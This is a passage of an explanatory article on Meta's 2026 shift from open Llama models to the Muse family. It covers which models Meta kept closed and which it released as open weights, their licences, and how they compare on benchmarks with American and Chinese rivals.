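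Avocado then ran late. The New York Times reported delays in March, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. What people told reporters in December about a closed release may have been accurate then, but Meta's plans were evidently still changing, which is a good reason not to treat it as a final decision. On 2 April The Next Web (2026) wrote that Avocado would be proprietary, but acknowledged there was no official statement about it.

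Axios gave the clearest account of Meta's intentions on 6 April, two days before the release. It reported that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models, and that Wang had indicated some of the largest would stay proprietary. Its sources called this a more hybrid strategy and did not expect a full return to Meta's earlier openness. Axios mentioned the open versions in its headline, while MediaPost, describing what appears to be the same plan, warned of a shift to "mostly closed" models.

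## Which models Meta released in 2026, and on what terms

From April 2026 Meta kept its best models closed, and from August it published the weights of weaker ones. Its first new model, Muse Spark, was closed. It then released two open-weight models, the small Muse Glimmer in August and the much larger Muse Spark Open in October. By then Meta also had Muse Wonder, which was stronger than either and available only through Meta's own services.

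| Date (2026) | Model | Parameters | Access | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark (formerly Avocado) | – | Closed | None |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | – | Closed | None |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | – | Closed | None |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Open-weight | Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | – | Closed | None |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | – | Closed | None |
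| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion active) | Open-weight | Muse Model License |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which is roughly its number of weights. It uses only 42 billion of them, about a twentieth, for each piece of text it processes. That makes it faster than you would expect from its full size, but a computer still has to hold all of them in memory.

### The closed launch

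Muse Spark powered Meta's chatbot at launch, and Meta was considering paid access for selected partners. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that Meta would withhold the model's architecture and code but hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026). Neither statement committed Meta to a date or a particular model.

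Muse Spark was good but not dominant. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put it ahead on some health and image-related tests and behind on coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The closed release is therefore easier to explain by the commercial reasons that Bloomberg's and CNBC's sources gave in December 2025 than by the model's power alone.

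Meta released two more closed versions that summer. When Zuckerberg announced Muse Spark 1.1 in July, he promoted its "very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). Version 1.2 followed in August with Muse Code, a programming assistant, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026). By then, Meta had gone 16 months without an open release in its main line of language models, and someone judging the company only by its releases could reasonably have concluded that it was finished with open models.

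### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

Zuckerberg answered that suspicion on 10 August in a 6,500-word essay. "We will resume releasing some open source models soon", he wrote, as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He explained that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running". He was conceding that Meta had stopped for a while ("resume") and would not return to its old practice ("some"). His explanation differs from the ones he gave investors in July 2025, when he talked about safety, the size of the models and the risk of helping competitors.

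In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued for openness mostly in terms of power, asking whether a few institutions would control superintelligence or everyone would have it as a tool. To explain how everyone would get it, he described free versions of Meta's services for billions of people and an auction that would set prices for those who wanted more computing power. Meta could do all of that with a closed model. The essay committed Meta more firmly to giving people access to AI than to publishing weights.

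Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg also opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to be the best in the world. According to Reuters, he complained that American developers faced more restrictions on training data than foreign ones and said US policy had to reduce that friction. His essay was partly lobbying, which is a reason to give Meta's releases more weight than his praise of openness. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, counted at least 16 mentions of open source but thought Llama was heading for retirement.

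According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board would gain the power to approve safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them. This could limit future releases.

Meta published Muse Glimmer the same day. It can run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card, and Meta trained it by distillation from the larger Muse Spark. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* called it a version of Meta's most powerful model. That is misleading because a distilled model usually lacks some of the larger model's ability, and people who download Glimmer do not get Muse Spark's weights.

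More significantly, Meta promised alongside Glimmer that it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, in the coming weeks.

Glimmer came about 16 months after Llama 4. The longest earlier gap between numbered versions of Llama was 12 months, from Llama 3 to Llama 4. Glimmer also came nine months after the first reports of LeCun's departure. During those nine months, Meta released no new language model that would have been evidence against the view that his exit meant the end of open models.

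### Muse Spark Open and Wang's rule

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish 1.3's, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Wang called 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model then available.

Meta released the open weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, without a version number. Lambert thought the model was most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training. The file name of the image in Meta's announcement supports this, since it includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". If he is right, Meta kept its August promise of a release in the "coming weeks", though it took more than nine weeks.

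Meta released these weights ten weeks after it launched version 1.2 and a little over six months after the first closed Muse Spark. It had promised the weights of its best model, but by the time it released them it had two better models, 1.3 and Muse Wonder.

Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, called the release a reversal. That overstates the change, since Axios had reported two days before Muse Spark came out that Meta planned to open some models and keep others closed.

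Wang stated the plan as a general policy. "We will generally not open-source our most powerful models", he told Bloomberg, in remarks that Constantin quoted. He gave "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons and added that Meta intended to keep releasing good open models. This was plainer than anything Meta had said in 2025, although "capabilities" might mean that stronger models are more dangerous if misused, or that Meta would rather not give away an advantage.

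Muse Wonder was the first model he applied the rule to. Developers can use it through Meta's paid interface and Muse Code, and the larger Muse Wonder Full is for Muse Code subscribers. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes part of the model's improvement over Muse Spark 1.3 to "larger, stronger base models", which fits the worry about size that Zuckerberg voiced in July 2025.

Size cannot be the whole reason Meta held back Muse Wonder, because Muse Spark Open is enormous too. Meta worked with Apple to make Muse Spark Open run on two linked Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes, so they fit only in compressed form. Few people own such hardware, but cloud companies can run the model for everyone else, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model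 to Date* (2026) named seven services that already did. Meta could have made the same arrangements for Muse Wonder, so safety and competition are the likelier reasons.

In an interview five weeks before Wang's rule, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. He seems to have been objecting to models that nobody outside the laboratory could use at all. A company can release a model to customers without publishing its weights, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, so his objection can be reconciled with Wang's rule, although Constantin saw a contradiction between them.

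She also suggested that European law rewards the split. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The exemption may help Glimmer, but it is a poor explanation for Muse Spark Open, whose licence has commercial restrictions that probably disqualify it.

### The two licences

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. Anyone may use, change and redistribute the weights and build a business on them. The main obligations are to include the licence and mark any modified files. The licence does not list forbidden uses, though Baseten's *Meta AI* also mentions a usage policy. Glimmer's terms are much freer than Llama's ever were. Glimmer may still not meet the strict definition of open-source AI because, as Griffin and Wagner pointed out, Meta did not share everything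 that went into making it.

Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open and described it as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". Lambert reviewed the terms and was less impressed. The licence allows internal research and internal applications, but products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must agree to an acceptable use policy. The terms also cover modified versions and the model's outputs, so Lambert thought it was legally unclear whether developers could safely train other models on text generated by Muse Spark Open.

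The most important condition is that a company deploying the model needs a separate licence from Meta if its whole business has revenue of more than $20 million a month. Lambert linked such thresholds to revenue sharing, in which a developer that gives its weights away can still demand a cut from large companies that charge customers to run the model.

Llama's licence instead sets a limit of 700 million monthly users, which only a handful of technology giants exceed. Far more companies make $20 million a month, the Muse limit. A firm with five million customers each paying $5 a month would exceed that limit with less than a hundredth of the users that Llama's licence allows.

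The Llama and Muse Spark Open licences have much the same effect for students, university laboratories and small start-ups. Mid-sized companies and cloud providers lost the most from the change. Lambert expected many of them to ignore the new terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He also noted that licences had not so far determined which models people adopted.

### How good the open model was

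Meta called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date". Lambert agreed, though he was critical of the licence. But the American competition had been weak. He counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, which the American company Reflection announced the same week.

He compared Muse Spark Open with four Chinese models, placing it above GLM 5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM 5.3 and the three-month-old Kimi K3. Even so, he estimated that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, and that American ones had gone from "largely irrelevant" for demanding users to "behind but relevant".

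Some observers suspected that the extra safety training had damaged the model, since it came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and scored lower. Lambert thought the damage was small. If the model was a version of 1.2, it had lost only one point on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Meta therefore doesn't appear to have seriously weakened the model before giving it away. Most of the gap between it and the best closed models comes from its age.

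Lambert ranked the Muse Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard tests, and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Kitson (2026) wrote in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta had provided no performance data on Muse Wonder, but Meta's announcement compares it with rival models.

Lambert's ranking dates from 17 October 2026, and Muse Spark Open may since have lost its lead among American models. He mentioned rumours of a few more strong open-weight models from other American organisations, and the French company Mistral had announced one but not yet released its weights.

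### Whether Meta abandoned open source

If abandoning open source means publishing no more models, the claim is false. Meta released two open-weight language models within ten weeks of each other, and Wang said more would follow. Meta also published other kinds of models, such as Segment Anything 3, which finds and outlines objects in images and video. It released that model's weights on 19 November 2025, the day of LeCun's memo, but this is only weak evidence about Meta's policy without him, because the work was finished while he was still there.

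If abandoning open-source AI means no longer publishing its best models, Meta has done so since 8 April 2026. During the Llama years, outsiders could normally download Meta's leading language model. Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, was an exception, but Meta never offered it as a closed product either. With Muse Spark, Meta for the first time built its flagship chatbot on a model whose weights it did not release.

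The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote that the closed Muse Spark "landed as a loss" for a lot of people, because Meta was the lab that had made open weights mainstream. He understood the decision but hoped Meta would revisit it.

Muse Spark Open only partly meets that hope, and critics can make a good case that it confirms the retreat. Developers who build on it start with a model that Meta has already surpassed, and if their business grows, they may have to negotiate with Meta, which competes with them. Unlike Llama users, they also cannot expect the next flagship to be open, since they learned in September that Meta had not decided whether to open 1.3. Siegler had raised the same problem in August, asking whether Meta would also open its next frontier model, code-named Watermelon, some time after launch, but Meta wasn't saying.

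Meta replies that a strong open model is valuable even if a stronger closed one exists, and that some models may be too dangerous to publish. Wang also told Bloomberg that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American. The first argument is convincing for users. Developers could download Llama 4 but were disappointed by it, whereas Muse Spark Open was good enough in October 2026 for Lambert to expect many people to build on it. The safety argument is harder to judge from outside, because keeping the stronger model closed also protects Meta's revenue.

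If Meta routinely waited ten weeks to open its models, the delay would be a minor drawback. Wang's wording is compatible with that practice, since Meta's most powerful model today will not remain so for long. But in the remarks Constantin quoted, Wang did not promise that Meta would ever open Muse Wonder.
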